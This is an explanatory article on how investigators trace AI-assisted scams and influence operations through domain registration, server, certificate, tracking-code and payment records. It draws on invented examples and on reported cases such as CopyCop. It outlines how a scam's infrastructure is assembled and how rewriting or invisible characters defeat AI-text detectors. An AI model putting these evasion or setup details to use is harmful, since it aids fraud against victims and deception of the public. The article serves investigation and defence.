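# Tracing AI-enabled fraud and influence operations through domains, hosting and payments

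## What an AI-enabled operation needs besides AI

Fraud uses deception to get money, and influence operations use it to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. In AI-enabled operations, the organizers use generative AI for part of the work, such as writing posts and sales patter, translating, making portraits, cloning voices and answering victims. Both kinds of operation are much older than language models and still depend on steps that have little to do with AI. Someone has to buy a domain name, rent a server, open accounts, pay for advertising and, in a scam, collect the money. Most of these steps create a record at a company the organizers do not control. Investigators at technology firms, banks, police forces, newsrooms and research institutes use these records to work out which websites and accounts belong together, who runs them and how to stop them.

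OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of its regular reports on abuse of its own service, describes the typical case as AI combined with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. AI-made content did not seem to determine whether an operation succeeded. Within a single batch of generated posts, some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others.

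### A scam and a fake newspaper

Norvale Capital is an invented investment firm. Its operators, who run the scam day to day, are six people in a rented office. They start by using a paid chatbot account to write the firm's history, biographies of three fund managers, forty versions of an advertisement and a script for calming doubtful customers in four languages. They create the managers' faces with an image generator. The operators could instead have used a self-hosted model, one that runs on their own or rented machines. No AI company would then see their prompts, but if they rented the machines, the rental company would still have a customer record.

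Next they buy a domain under a false name from a registrar, a company that sells domain names and keeps the buyer's details. They rent a server and put up a website with a fake trading dashboard. They get an encryption certificate so that browsers treat the connection as secure. They also put the site behind a content delivery network, a service such as Cloudflare that relays traffic between visitors and the server. Anyone who looks up the site's address now finds the network's machines instead of Norvale's server.

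Advertisements on a social network, aimed at people over fifty-five who follow finance pages, then lead victims to the site, where they enter a phone number in a form. A "personal adviser" takes over on a messaging app, and the chatbot drafts the replies. The first deposit is 250 euros by card, and the dashboard shows it growing. Larger deposits go by bank transfer to an account in the name of a recruited stranger, or as cryptocurrency to a wallet. When a victim asks to withdraw, the adviser demands a "tax" first. Card networks, bank transfers and cryptocurrency are all payment rails, or routes for moving money, and the scam needs at least one to stay open until the money can no longer be recovered.

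In an operation that OpenAI called Date Bait, scammers bought social media ads for a fake dating service, "Klub Romantis," aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where human workers and automated replies steered them toward paid "missions." The men paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI divides such scams into a ping (the cold contact), a zing (stirring up emotion) and a sting (taking the money). The scammers used AI at every stage, but without the ads and payment accounts they would have had neither targets nor income. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes another network, in the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

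The *Wexmouth Courier*, also invented, is a local news site for a town with no newspaper. Its sponsor, the state, company or person that orders or pays for an operation, is a construction firm that wants to win a harbor contract over a rival. The firm hires a marketing agency abroad, whose staff are the operators. They buy the *Courier*'s domain and, on the same afternoon, eleven more for other towns. All twelve sites sit on one server behind a content delivery network. A language model rewrites sixty real stories a day from other outlets so that the sites look active, and once a week the staff add a made-up report of bribery by the rival. They also add a visitor-counting tag to the pages. To distribute the stories, they buy a Facebook page with 9,000 followers, rename it, and have fifty fake accounts comment under its posts. The operation succeeds when a genuine regional paper repeats the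 bribery story.

Renaming a page is a common trick. In Operation No Bell, which placed pro-Russian articles in African media, OpenAI found a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" that was originally called "Farmtown5." Money also moves differently in the *Courier*'s case, from the sponsor to the agency and on to suppliers, so there is no defrauded customer to give police a bank statement.

| Component | What the record contains | Who holds it | What outsiders can see |
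|---|---|---|---|
| AI model account | Prompts, outputs, login addresses, contact and payment details | AI company; nobody, if the model is self-hosted | Nothing |
| Email addresses and phone numbers | Sign-up details, logins, recovery contacts | Email and phone companies | The address or number, where the operators publish it |
| Domain | Date of purchase, registrar, buyer's name and payment | Registrar | Usually the date and registrar; often not the name |
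| Server | Customer account, payments, logins, stored files | Hosting company | The server's address, unless a content delivery network hides it |
| Links between domains and addresses | Which domain pointed to which server address, and when | Companies that keep passive DNS, a stored history of these links | Much of it, often for a fee |
| Encryption certificate | The domain names it covers and the date of issue | Certificate logs, which are public lists | Everything in the log |
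| Content delivery network | Customer account and the real server's address | The network company | Only that the site uses the network |
| Visitor-counting and advertising tags | An account number, which may recur on several sites | Analytics or advertising company | The number, in the page's code |
| Advertising and social media accounts | Who paid, whom they targeted, who manages a page, logins | The platform | Sometimes a page's former names and its managers' countries |
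| Messaging accounts | Phone number, logins | Messaging company | A user name or number |
| Payment rails | Account holders, sums, dates | Banks, card processors, cryptocurrency exchanges | Many cryptocurrency transfers, without names |

The right-hand column contains few names. An outsider can often establish that two websites have something in common, but the records most likely to identify a person are held by companies, which release them under a legal order or voluntarily. Some hosting companies, which investigators call bulletproof hosts, make a business of knowingly ignoring complaints and legal requests about their customers. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) rates financial records as often the strongest evidence of who controls an operation, and as the hardest to get.

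### The limits of content detection

It would be simpler to recognize the *Courier*'s articles and Norvale's videos as fakes just by looking at them. Content detection here means judging from a text, image, voice or video alone whether AI made it or whether it is deceptive. Software exists for judging whether AI made something, and it works well on unaltered AI-generated text.

Detection works much less well once a person or a program has altered the text. *ARB* (2026) is a benchmark that compares versions of the same source texts. According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), two well-known detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 91–94% of directly generated text but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten, when set to flag 1% of human writing by mistake. The *Courier*'s staff rewrite other people's stories all day, and an honest reporter who asks a chatbot to tidy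 a draft is also having human text rewritten. It is not obvious that a detector should flag either of them.

Altering human-written documents can also raise false alarms. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), at the same 1% setting, paraphrasing the documents pushed Binoculars' false alarms to 14%, and inserting zero-width characters, which a reader cannot see, pushed them to 62%. The hidden characters pushed false alarms to 98% for a detector based on simple word likelihoods but did not affect two trained classifiers, RADAR and RoBERTa, so the weakness lies in particular designs. Rewriting AI text does not always help an evader. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a light rewrite left ChatGPT's text at least as easy to detect as before, and only a second, heavier rewrite cut one detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. Operators have good reason to do the second rewrite, and some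 already remove punctuation that readers associate with AI.

The most informative tests of image, audio and video detectors use material that actually circulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection platform. It scored detectors by AUC, a standard measure of how reliably they rank fakes above genuine items. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier academic benchmarks. Commercial tools did better but did not match human forensic analysts. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung later tuned a simple open model to 81% accuracy on this benchmark, close to the best commercial tool's 82%. A detector that is wrong on nearly one item in five is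 a poor basis for an accusation. Because the material dates from 2024, these figures don't describe current generators or detectors.

Investigators need to know who ordered a text and whether those people are lying about who they are. Even a perfect detector of AI text would reveal little about either, because legitimate AI use is now so common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 news articles appear in a region in a month. The *Courier* network publishes 500 of them, all made with AI. Honest publishers use AI for another 30,000, and people write the remaining 69,500 unaided. A detector that catches 92% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag 28,755 articles, of which 460, or 1.6%, belong to the operation. A perfect detector would flag 30,500 articles, of which 500, also 1.6%, belong to the operation.

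A perfect detector of AI-generated content would also miss some operations, because people wrote the material that mattered. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned a group of accounts originating in Russia that promoted the "International Burke Institute," a self-described expert community based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI's models had not generated the content of the institute's website. The site carried copied and misattributed academic work, and the operators used ChatGPT for the promotional posts that sent readers there. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026), researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

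In a case two months later, Russian operatives appear to have used an invented identity to run a fake "Social Research Center" in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the center published seems to have been original research by local employees, who presumably wrote it themselves and did not know whom they were working for. The deception was about who controlled the center, which a reader could not have learned from the text.

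### Which parts, which operator, which sponsor

Attribution means stating, with a degree of confidence, who is responsible for an activity. Published reports often use the word for three findings without separating them: that certain websites, accounts or wallets are under common control and so form a cluster, who operates the cluster, and who sponsors it. Each needs different evidence. In the *Courier*'s case, a shared visitor-counting number might tie the twelve sites together, and the hosting company's billing records might lead to the operator, the marketing agency. Neither would reveal the sponsor, the construction firm, which an investigator could identify only through a contract, a payment, a message or an employee willing to talk.

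The operation OpenAI calls Trolling Stone shows that an operation's parts can be easier to identify than the people behind it. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and harassed the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage of him. There is good evidence of the parts. Users in several countries produced matching material for the same Facebook pages, which posed as Argentine news outlets and all dated from October 14–15, 2025. Some users also passed along instructions on how many comments to post a day. OpenAI identified the operators mostly by country. It said parts of the activity "very likely" originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that the Pakistani part had a connection to a for-hire actor. It did not name who did the hiring, and the obvious answer, Rudnev's supporters, would only be a guess.

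Sponsors are harder to identify when governments are involved, because a government's ties to an operation can be close or loose. The standard example is the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg "troll farm" whose staff posed as ordinary social media users. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) note that the Russian government did not own the agency, although the agency probably acted on the government's behalf or under its instructions. This arrangement let President Putin distance himself from the agency. Phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" obscure the relationship, and Pamment and Smith complain that writers rarely define them.

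Smith and colleagues list more exact wordings. An investigator may be able to say only that the actors are based in a certain country, or that they are individuals associated with a certain organization. With better evidence, the investigator may be able to say that the organization acted on behalf of a state, or that named individuals did so while working for the organization. Much published attribution makes only the weaker claims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, for instance, describes two clusters of accounts as "likely originating from China," which gives a likely location but does not attribute the accounts to the Chinese government.

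### Kinds of evidence and degrees of confidence

Pamment and Smith sort the evidence for such claims into three types. Technical evidence is the digital trace an operation leaves, such as a domain's owner, a server address or a payment. Behavioral evidence concerns how the operators work, including when accounts post, what they share and how they boost one another. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political situation and who benefits. For the *Courier*, the shared server is technical evidence, the fifty accounts that comment within minutes of each post are behavioral, and the fact that every invented story hurts one bidder for the harbor contract is contextual. Pamment and Smith add a legal and ethical assessment of whether publishing the accusation is proportionate and what it might lead to, from a libel suit to a diplomatic quarrel.

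The framework also separates evidence by source. Anyone can collect open-source evidence, while proprietary evidence belongs to a company such as a platform, and classified evidence belongs to a government. The same type of evidence can be much stronger from one source than from another. An outsider may see when an account posts, while the platform also sees the account's email address and network connection.

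Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to gather and to misuse. Operators can design a campaign to look like somebody else's, and real people hold most of the opinions that influence operations push. Yet when Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports from 24 organizations, they found narrative analysis in 83% of them and a search for domain ownership in 15%. Only 19 reports made their own attribution. Another 26 cited someone else's, and ten added evidence to an outside attribution. These outside attributions usually came from a platform that had announced its conclusion without releasing the technical data. Several reports naming the same culprit may therefore rest on one company's unpublished records, and a reader who counts them as independent confirmations will be too confident.

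Microsoft has adopted a version of the framework, and Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Attribution framework used by Microsoft* records its use in attributing an operation against the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) grades its conclusions in the language of the US intelligence agencies:

- **High confidence** generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
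- **Moderate confidence** means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for the top grade.
- **Low confidence** means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that there are serious doubts about the sources.

Analysts use words such as "likely" and "probably" to state how probable a claim is, and a confidence grade to rate the evidence behind that judgment. An analyst can reasonably think something likely and have low confidence in that view. In practice the two get mixed. Smith and colleagues compare several scales on a range from 0 to 100 and place Microsoft's "high confidence" between 60 and 79, next to "likely," although Microsoft's own paper attaches no numbers to its grades. The British government's scale defines "unlikely" as 25–35% and "highly likely" as 80–90%. Smith and colleagues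 conclude that the choice of scale matters less than defining each grade.

They also advise giving a range when confidence varies within one case. A report on the *Courier* might express high confidence that the twelve sites form a cluster, moderate confidence that the agency runs them and low confidence that the construction firm is paying. A headline would probably include only the claim about the construction firm, which is the least certain of the three.

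### Tracing and disrupting

Identifying who is behind an operation does not necessarily stop it. After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, traced a set of substitute websites back to RT. According to Smith and colleagues, more than 85% of visits to these sites came from EU countries. Pamment and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers bought more than 50,000 fake social media engagements for 300 euros and reported them to the platforms. A month later, 80% of the accounts involved were still active.

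A company can also disrupt an operation before fully understanding it. OpenAI banned the Date Bait accounts after concluding that the activity very likely originated in Cambodia, but it did not publicly name any operators. The ban did not by itself close the scammers' Telegram channels or bank accounts, and OpenAI could not verify how much they had been earning.

Norvale's registrar could likewise suspend its domain after one good complaint, without knowing who bought it. The six operators would still have their server, scripts and list of phone numbers, and could be running the same dashboard under a new name by evening. If a bank instead froze the account that receives the transfers, they would have to recruit another stranger before they could receive more, and a victim whose money was still in the account might get it back.

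## Linking websites through registration, certificate and server records

An investigator who comes across the *Wexmouth Courier* has one suspicious website and does not know that eleven more exist. She looks for related sites through indicators, the checkable technical traces an operation leaves, such as a domain, a server address or an email address. A pivot is a step from a known indicator to others that share a trait with it. For example, she can pivot from a server address to every domain that has pointed to it.

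### How a pivot search works

She first records these details from the *Courier*'s site: the domain's purchase date and registrar, the server addresses it has pointed to, its encryption certificates, the theme that controls its layout, and the account number in its visitor-counting tag. Then she searches for each separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the registrar sold 9,000 domains that day and that 40,000 sites use the theme. The site's current address belongs to the content delivery network, which uses it for thousands of other customers. The tag number appears on five other sites, all offering local news for towns without a newspaper.

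The tag is the best lead. She discards the theme and the network's address because too many unrelated sites share them. The 9,000 domains mean nothing as a group but are few enough to filter, so she searches them for names that combine a town with a word like "courier" or "gazette." The search leaves fourteen domains, including the five she already had.

Next she tests the fourteen sites with evidence she didn't use to find them. Sites found through a shared tag will all have that tag, so it can't also confirm that they are linked. She checks whether they publish the same rewritten stories within minutes of the *Courier*, and whether their pages have the same underlying structure. Eleven pass. The other three turn out to be a real weekly paper, a church newsletter and an empty page.

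Then she repeats the search, starting from each of the eleven sites. One was online for a day before the staff hid it behind the content delivery network, and a passive DNS company recorded the real server's address. She requests the *Courier*'s front page from that server and receives it, which confirms that both sites run on the same machine. She stops when a new round produces only sites she already has or candidates that fail the tests.

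Deciding which shared traits to trust most is partly a matter of judgment. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Armenian outlet CivilNet, treats shared tracking codes, author accounts and email addresses as strong signals because they reflect an operator's deliberate choices. It treats shared server addresses, themes, page structure and images as supporting signals. A shared hosting company or popular plugin is only context, and DFRLab never groups sites based on either of these alone.

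Several research teams have applied such methods to CopyCop, a network of fake news sites filled with AI-rewritten articles. They identify its main operator as John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network. VIGINUM, a French government service that investigates foreign digital interference, distinguishes them in its May 2025 report. It describes Storm-1516 as the wider operation that invents stories and gets others to repeat them, and CopyCop as the set of websites, which other Russian operations also use.

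### Registration data

Registration data, formerly called WHOIS data, records who registered a domain, when, and through which registrar. Operators leave patterns in it because buying domains one at a time is tedious. On May 10, 2024 alone, according to VIGINUM, Dougan registered at least 84 domains with names like those of news outlets. Registrars also ask for a contact email, and a person who needs dozens of domains will probably reuse an address.

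A shared registration date alone is weak evidence, since thousands of unrelated people buy domains on any given day. It mainly helps investigators choose which domains to search further. Names and email addresses narrow the search far more, but a buyer can invent a name, and many registrars publish a privacy service's details in place of the customer's. Two sites that list the same privacy service may therefore share only a registrar that provides it.

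A domain's registration date is more informative when compared with the date of a related event. Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of online campaigns, describes a site that impersonated a real-estate firm in a Storm-1516 story. The site's domain was registered on October 21, 2025, six days before the story began to spread. The short gap suggests planning, but it doesn't identify the planner.

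A domain's old ownership records can mislead investigators. Two sites in the Armenian investigation, Armenia Daily and Daily Armenia, use domains that once belonged to a news company and a travel company. After a gap of several years in the ownership records, somebody registered both domains again through an intermediary in October and November 2025. The news company told DFRLab that it had had no involvement with its domain since February 2019. An investigator who relied on the oldest record would have accused two uninvolved businesses. DFRLab suspects that the operators wanted old domains because search engines tend to rank them above new ones.

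### Server addresses and passive DNS

A domain has to point to a numerical server address before anyone can visit the site. Operators put many sites on one server because it is cheaper and leaves only one machine to maintain. Passive DNS records keep a site's old address after it moves. In May 2024, a French-language site carried a false story that Paris had renamed a bridge in honor of the Red Army. VIGINUM found the site on the same address as at least eleven others tied to Dougan, including one for his security business.

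How strongly a shared IP address links two websites depends on the type of server. A customer who rents a whole server, physical or virtual, normally has sole use of its address. On cheap shared hosting, hundreds of unrelated customers may share one address. Even more unrelated sites share the addresses of a content delivery network. To find the server behind such a network, investigators commonly look up where the domain pointed before it joined, look for a subdomain that the operator forgot to protect, or search a service that scans the internet's servers and stores what each one returns.

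Dates also affect whether a shared server suggests common control. In the Armenian investigation, three established Turkish news sites appeared to share a server, but DFRLab found from dated records that one was there on a single day in February 2022, more than a year before the other two. The remaining overlaps among the Turkish sites were mostly addresses owned by Cloudflare. A search that ignored dates and address owners would have grouped newspapers with quite different politics and no common operator.

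VIGINUM sometimes also reports that two sites have nearby IP addresses. A fake site for Ensemble, President Macron's electoral coalition, shared two IP addresses with a known CopyCop site posing as a Berlin newspaper. It also had an address a few numbers away from that of another CopyCop site, for an invented casino hotel. The shared addresses are useful evidence of a link, but the nearby one shows little more than that both customers used the same hosting company, so it would be a poor reason to count a site as part of the network.

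People whose websites share a server may have different roles, even when the link is well established. Dougan hosted websites for three pro-Russian American commentators, one of whom, Mike Jones, later fell out with him and has since debunked several Storm-1516 stories. The shared hosting does not show who wrote what. DFRLab's *Moldovan ‘Traitors’ portal linked to Russian cybercrime group* (2025) used DNS records and a comparison of addresses to link a site that listed Moldovan politicians as traitors to Aeza Group, a Russian provider of online infrastructure. Such evidence identifies a supplier, but an investigator would need more than the server address to show that the supplier also took part in the campaign.

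### Certificates

An investigator can search the public certificate logs for a domain and find its subdomains, often before anyone has advertised them. One certificate may cover several domains because the operator, or software on the server, requested it for all of them. Two sites that share a certificate have therefore usually shared a server or an administrator at some point.

The main exceptions are companies that handle certificates for their customers. Some content delivery networks and hosting companies have put unrelated customers on one certificate. A log entry shows that an issuer created a certificate, but not whether the site went live or what it published. Issue dates need the same care as registration dates, since free certificates expire after a few months and renew automatically. DFRLab gave weight to the new certificates that a group of Armenian-language sites received between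 November 18 and 29, 2025, because six of the sites were moving to the same server address around the same time.

### Templates, files and tracking codes

Most of these sites run on WordPress, free software for publishing web pages, with a theme that sets the layout. Operators can copy a site and rename it in minutes, so they reuse the theme, plugins and settings. But themes are commercial products with many honest users, so a shared theme doesn't prove that two sites have the same operator. Several CopyCop sites have used a theme called Zeen, and some still displayed its sample masthead, "The World Times," as would the site of any other buyer who forgot to change it.

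A finer comparison measures how similarly the elements of two pages are nested. DFRLab scores this similarity from 0 to 100 and says unrelated sites usually score below 50. Armenia Daily scored 88.3 against the *Toronto Journal*, a fake Canadian outlet, and 81.1 against a fake French one. These scores are high for sites in different languages, but much of the similarity comes from a shared theme, Fox, with overlapping plugins and settings, so the structure score and the theme are partly the same evidence. Comparing the sites with unrelated sites that also use Fox would be a stricter test than comparing them with news sites in general.

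Operators reuse the account numbers in visitor-counting and advertising tags because one account shows the traffic for all their sites together or collects all the advertising income. A match can still mislead when a web design agency uses its own account for all its clients, or when someone copies a page along with its tracking code. Operators can also avoid the link by opening separate accounts. No two sites in the group of English- and French-language sites that DFRLab examined shared a tracking code.

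### CopyCop's early mistakes

The public trail to Dougan stems largely from a false story about Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. In October 2023, social media users spread the claim that she had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. One outlet that carried it, *DC Weekly*, presented itself as a Washington newspaper with seventeen writers. Linvill and Warren (2023) found no genuine journalist among them in *Infektion's Evolution*, a report from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub.

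The *DC Weekly* domain went inactive in late 2018 and became active again in April 2021. It then shared a server address with Dougan's personal website, two sites selling his books, and the site of a security firm called Falcon Eye Tech. An early registration record listed the owner as "Mark Dugan." *DC Weekly* and Falcon Eye also shared an encryption certificate, and both sites ran on WordPress with a first author called "Devlin."

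An invented name in a registration record could be an attempt to frame somebody, and strangers can share a server. All four matches together are much harder to explain innocently, especially the certificate and the author name. Timing also helped Linvill and Warren, because by the end of 2023 *DC Weekly* was behind Cloudflare, and a search that began with its address at that point would have failed.

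After this kind of exposure, the operators became more careful. VIGINUM observed that from January 2024 they increasingly used Cloudflare and stopped making the mistakes described in public reports. They chose widely used services and shared servers, sometimes in the country they were targeting, and gave almost every site a different WordPress template.

### The 35 American sites

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports 35 new sites that its analysts identified in April 2025, with names such as *Silver City News* and *Windy City Mirror*. All 35 domains were registered on January 29, 2025. Cloudflare hid where most of the sites were hosted, but the analysts concluded that all were almost certainly on one server at Linode, a hosting company owned by Akamai. Linode mainly rents out virtual servers with their own addresses, so this would be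 much stronger evidence of a link than a shared-hosting address.

Recorded Future doesn't explain how it identified the server behind Cloudflare. It links to a record from Censys, a company that scans servers across the internet. Such a scan can find a server that delivers a hidden site's page or certificate directly. Recorded Future could plausibly have found the server this way, but readers can't retrace the steps from the published report, and the server is the main evidence linking the 35 sites to anything else.

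The analysts then looked for other sites on the server and found the Africa edition of "Truefact," a fictional fact-checking organization. Somebody had registered the Truefact domain in March 2025 and created nine subdomains beginning with labels such as "france," "germany" and "turkey." The subdomains began hosting CopyCop sites on July 1. Some published in Swahili, Turkish and Ukrainian, which the network had not used before.

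The Germany subdomain was on a different server, with a Russian address. That server almost certainly also hosted several of Dougan's projects and *Clear Story News*, a site researchers had already attributed to CopyCop. Two of the French subdomains began as copies of older sites that had targeted France's 2024 elections.

Three links therefore connect the 35 sites to Dougan. The sites share the Linode server with Truefact's Africa edition, the Africa and Germany editions are subdomains of one domain, and the Germany edition shares a server with Dougan's projects. The second link is the strongest, because only someone who controls a domain's settings can create subdomains under it. The first and third depend on Recorded Future having correctly identified which sites each server hosted, and on no unrelated people having used the same servers.

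Only six of the 35 had carried original planted stories or been mentioned on social media by the time of the report. An article on one of them, *Silver City News*, contained a note saying that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary." The other 29 were republishing ordinary news. Finding them at that stage is the most useful result, since platforms and newsrooms could watch for those names before a false story appeared there. However, the attribution of those 29 is harder to check because they had no planted stories to compare with the network's earlier ones, and a site full of rewritten news could also belong to someone who only wants advertising income.

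### French sites, throwaway emails and mirrors

Recorded Future also reports at least 141 new sites posing as French media, most dating from February to June 2025. The buyers registered them in small groups, using at least 43 throwaway email addresses from Gmail, Proton Mail and Zoho Mail. Each email address leads only to the few domains registered with it, so an investigator needs other shared traits to link the groups. For the French sites, the company lists just seven server addresses, and it does not say whether unrelated customers also use those servers.

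One search that the company links to suggests how such sites are found. It returns every site with a French domain ending that runs WordPress on one particular hosting network. Each condition alone would match an enormous number of ordinary sites, but together they produce a list short enough for a person to read. The *Courier* investigator's filter for newspaper-like names works the same way.

The pivots also led to an older website for a nonexistent royalist party. It had been online since August 2024, and its owner had registered it with an email address that matched the party's name. The site did not use WordPress or publish AI-written articles, and nobody seemed to have mentioned it anywhere. The hosting it shared with the new French sites connected it to CopyCop. Recorded Future calls this connection only "likely," which seems right because the shared hosting is the only useful link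 and the site has no obvious purpose.

The count of 141 is too high. Nearly 40 of the roughly 140 entries on the published list are mirrors, which are copies of other sites on the list, leaving roughly 100 separate French domains. That is still a large operation, but counting each entry as a new publication would overstate its size by more than a third. The report's overall figure of 200 new websites appears to include the mirrors too.

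Each mirror is a copy of one site on a subdomain of another. *La France Souveraine*, for example, had its own domain and a copy on a subdomain of *Savoir Tout*. The copy's address was the first site's full domain followed by the second's. Recorded Future took these examples from certificate logs, where a search for *Savoir Tout* returns the combined name. The company says the mirrors are almost certainly meant to reach more readers and survive takedowns. If a registrar suspended *La France Souveraine*'s domain, the copy would stay online for as long as *Savoir Tout* did.

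The mirrors may instead have been created automatically. Some hosting control panels, including the widely used cPanel, can create a subdomain of this form when a customer adds a second domain to an existing account, and certificates for it may then be issued without a separate request. The list fits this explanation fairly well, because three other sites are attached to *Infos du Pays*, as they would be if it were the main domain on an account and the other three had been added to it. In that case the mirrors would be a side effect of the hosting setup rather than a sign of planning. They would also be better evidence of common control, because the domains would have belonged to one hosting account.

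A combined name, whether or not cPanel created it, is stronger evidence about *Savoir Tout*, whose domain it uses, than about *La France Souveraine*. The owner of *Savoir Tout* could have put any name in front of the domain, including a stranger's, as fraudsters do to imitate banks. The matching pages and hosting are also needed to infer that *La France Souveraine* is under the same control.

### Checking Recorded Future against VIGINUM and Clemson

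By March 25, 2025, VIGINUM had linked at least 293 current and former sites to CopyCop through similarities in how the operators registered, configured and used the domains. None of the 35 American sites is on its list, although they were almost eight weeks old by then. None of the new French sites is on it either, but some of them did not yet exist. VIGINUM's report therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that the 35 American sites belong to the network, and the only evidence for that claim comes from Recorded Future.

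The older links in the chain are better supported. VIGINUM lists *Clear Story News* and one of the Dougan projects that Recorded Future placed on the Russian server. It also lists the two French election sites that Truefact copied, and it had found one of them, *Vérité Cachée*, on the same address as Falcon Eye, the security firm that shared a certificate with *DC Weekly* in Linvill and Warren's report. Three teams with different starting points thus found overlapping groups of sites linked to the same man. Their findings were not fully independent, since VIGINUM drew on open-source findings and cites both Recorded Future and Clemson, but VIGINUM also published addresses and domain lists that others can check.

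Later work supports parts of Recorded Future's other lists. DFRLab compared the sites' page structure and matched Armenia Daily with the *Toronto Journal* and one of the French sites. DFRLab chose its sample from sites that others had already associated with Storm-1516, so the comparison could check the grouping but could not reveal a bias in the original selection.

### The network in 2026

DFRLab documented 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia between June 2025 and June 2026, most of them aimed at Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan before the 2026 parliamentary election. It also noted that Clemson researchers had found commercial marketing accounts promoting Storm-1516 stories before Hungary's 2026 election.

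The English- and French-language sites in these campaigns had become difficult to connect through servers. Five used the hosting company Hostinger and four had used Shinjiru, a Malaysian host, but no two sites shared an address or a certificate. The remaining links were the Fox theme, a similar page structure and, for the closest pair, a shared author. On this evidence, DFRLab considers ten of the sites highly likely to have the same builder. The common theme is unusual given VIGINUM's observation that the operators almost always varied their templates. They may have relaxed this practice, or different people may have built this batch.

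A separate group of eighteen Armenian-language sites used sixteen different themes, but their image file names linked them. Every site used short random names drawn from the same restricted set of letters and digits. DFRLab looked for this pattern on 43 other Armenian outlets, including pro-Russian ones, and found it on none. The eighteen sites also shared 476 identical images, typically under a different name on each site. One custom publishing tool appears to have supplied all eighteen.

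On May 13, 2026, the same image appeared on fifteen of the eighteen sites within 45 minutes, each time with a file name in a new style. From that day, none of the eighteen used the old pattern. A search based on the old file names would miss everything they have published since, but the simultaneous switch is evidence of central control. DFRLab says its technical analysis shows that the sites in each group have a common origin, but does not by itself attribute them to Storm-1516 or a named operator.

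The operation has also moved toward websites that other people own. Established Turkish outlets were the first to report more than half of the stories in the campaigns DFRLab studied, and Storm-1516's accounts on X then quoted "Turkish media reports." DFRLab ran the same technical comparison on these outlets and found no meaningful connection between them. It did not establish that they were knowingly involved. Pivoting can find sites that an operator builds, but when a real newspaper prints a planted story, the newspaper's own server, staff and history don't lead back to the person who supplied the story.

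### REST Media and Rybar

Technical links can also correct a mistaken attribution. REST Media appeared in late June 2025 as an anonymous "analytical" portal and published attacks on Moldova's pro-European leaders before the country's September election. Its posts spread through the same accounts that promoted Storm-1516 stories. A later *Disinformation update* from Gnida Project, a research group that follows the network closely, explains that it was natural to assume the site was Dougan's. Further findings showed that this assumption was wrong.

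DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025) traced REST instead to Rybar, a pro-Russian military blog and propaganda operation with more than a million Telegram followers. Gnida Project, in its *Disinformation update* on the election, called DFRLab's evidence undeniable and said its own research had led to the same conclusion. REST and other Rybar sites overlapped in, among other things, their hosting company and their server and WordPress configurations.

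Some of these traits are much stronger evidence than others. DFRLab later ranked the choice of hosting company as only context. Configurations are stronger evidence because an administrator who sets up several servers tends to install the same software, change the same settings and leave the same defaults in place. Each additional match rules out more unrelated sites. A contractor who worked for two clients could produce the same pattern, so a matching setup points most directly to whoever built the servers.

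The accounts that promoted REST were weaker evidence of who owned it, because an operator can borrow or pay for someone else's audience. VIGINUM believes that Storm-1516's operators pay many of the people who spread its stories, and those people may well work for others too.

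## How much a shared technical trait proves

A shared server or registrar is stronger evidence of a common operator when fewer unrelated sites share it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing how often sites under common control share a trait by how often unrelated sites do. If 70% of an operator's other sites use the same registrar as the first one found, and 10% of unrelated sites also use it, the ratio is 7. With a ratio of 1, the match provides no evidence of a common operator.

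### Combining several matches

Suppose the *Courier* investigator finds the *Tarnley Gazette*, whose domain was registered with the same registrar on the same day and whose site is on the same server. All the figures in this example are invented. Before considering any match, she estimates how common the *Courier*'s sister sites are. The pool of new domains she is searching contains one sister site for every 10,000 unrelated sites, so the prior odds are 1 to 10,000.

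| Shared trait | How many sister sites share it | How many unrelated sites share it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Registration day | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Server, if few others use it | 10% | 0.02% | 500 |
| Server, if it is a crowded shared host | 10% | 2% | 5 |

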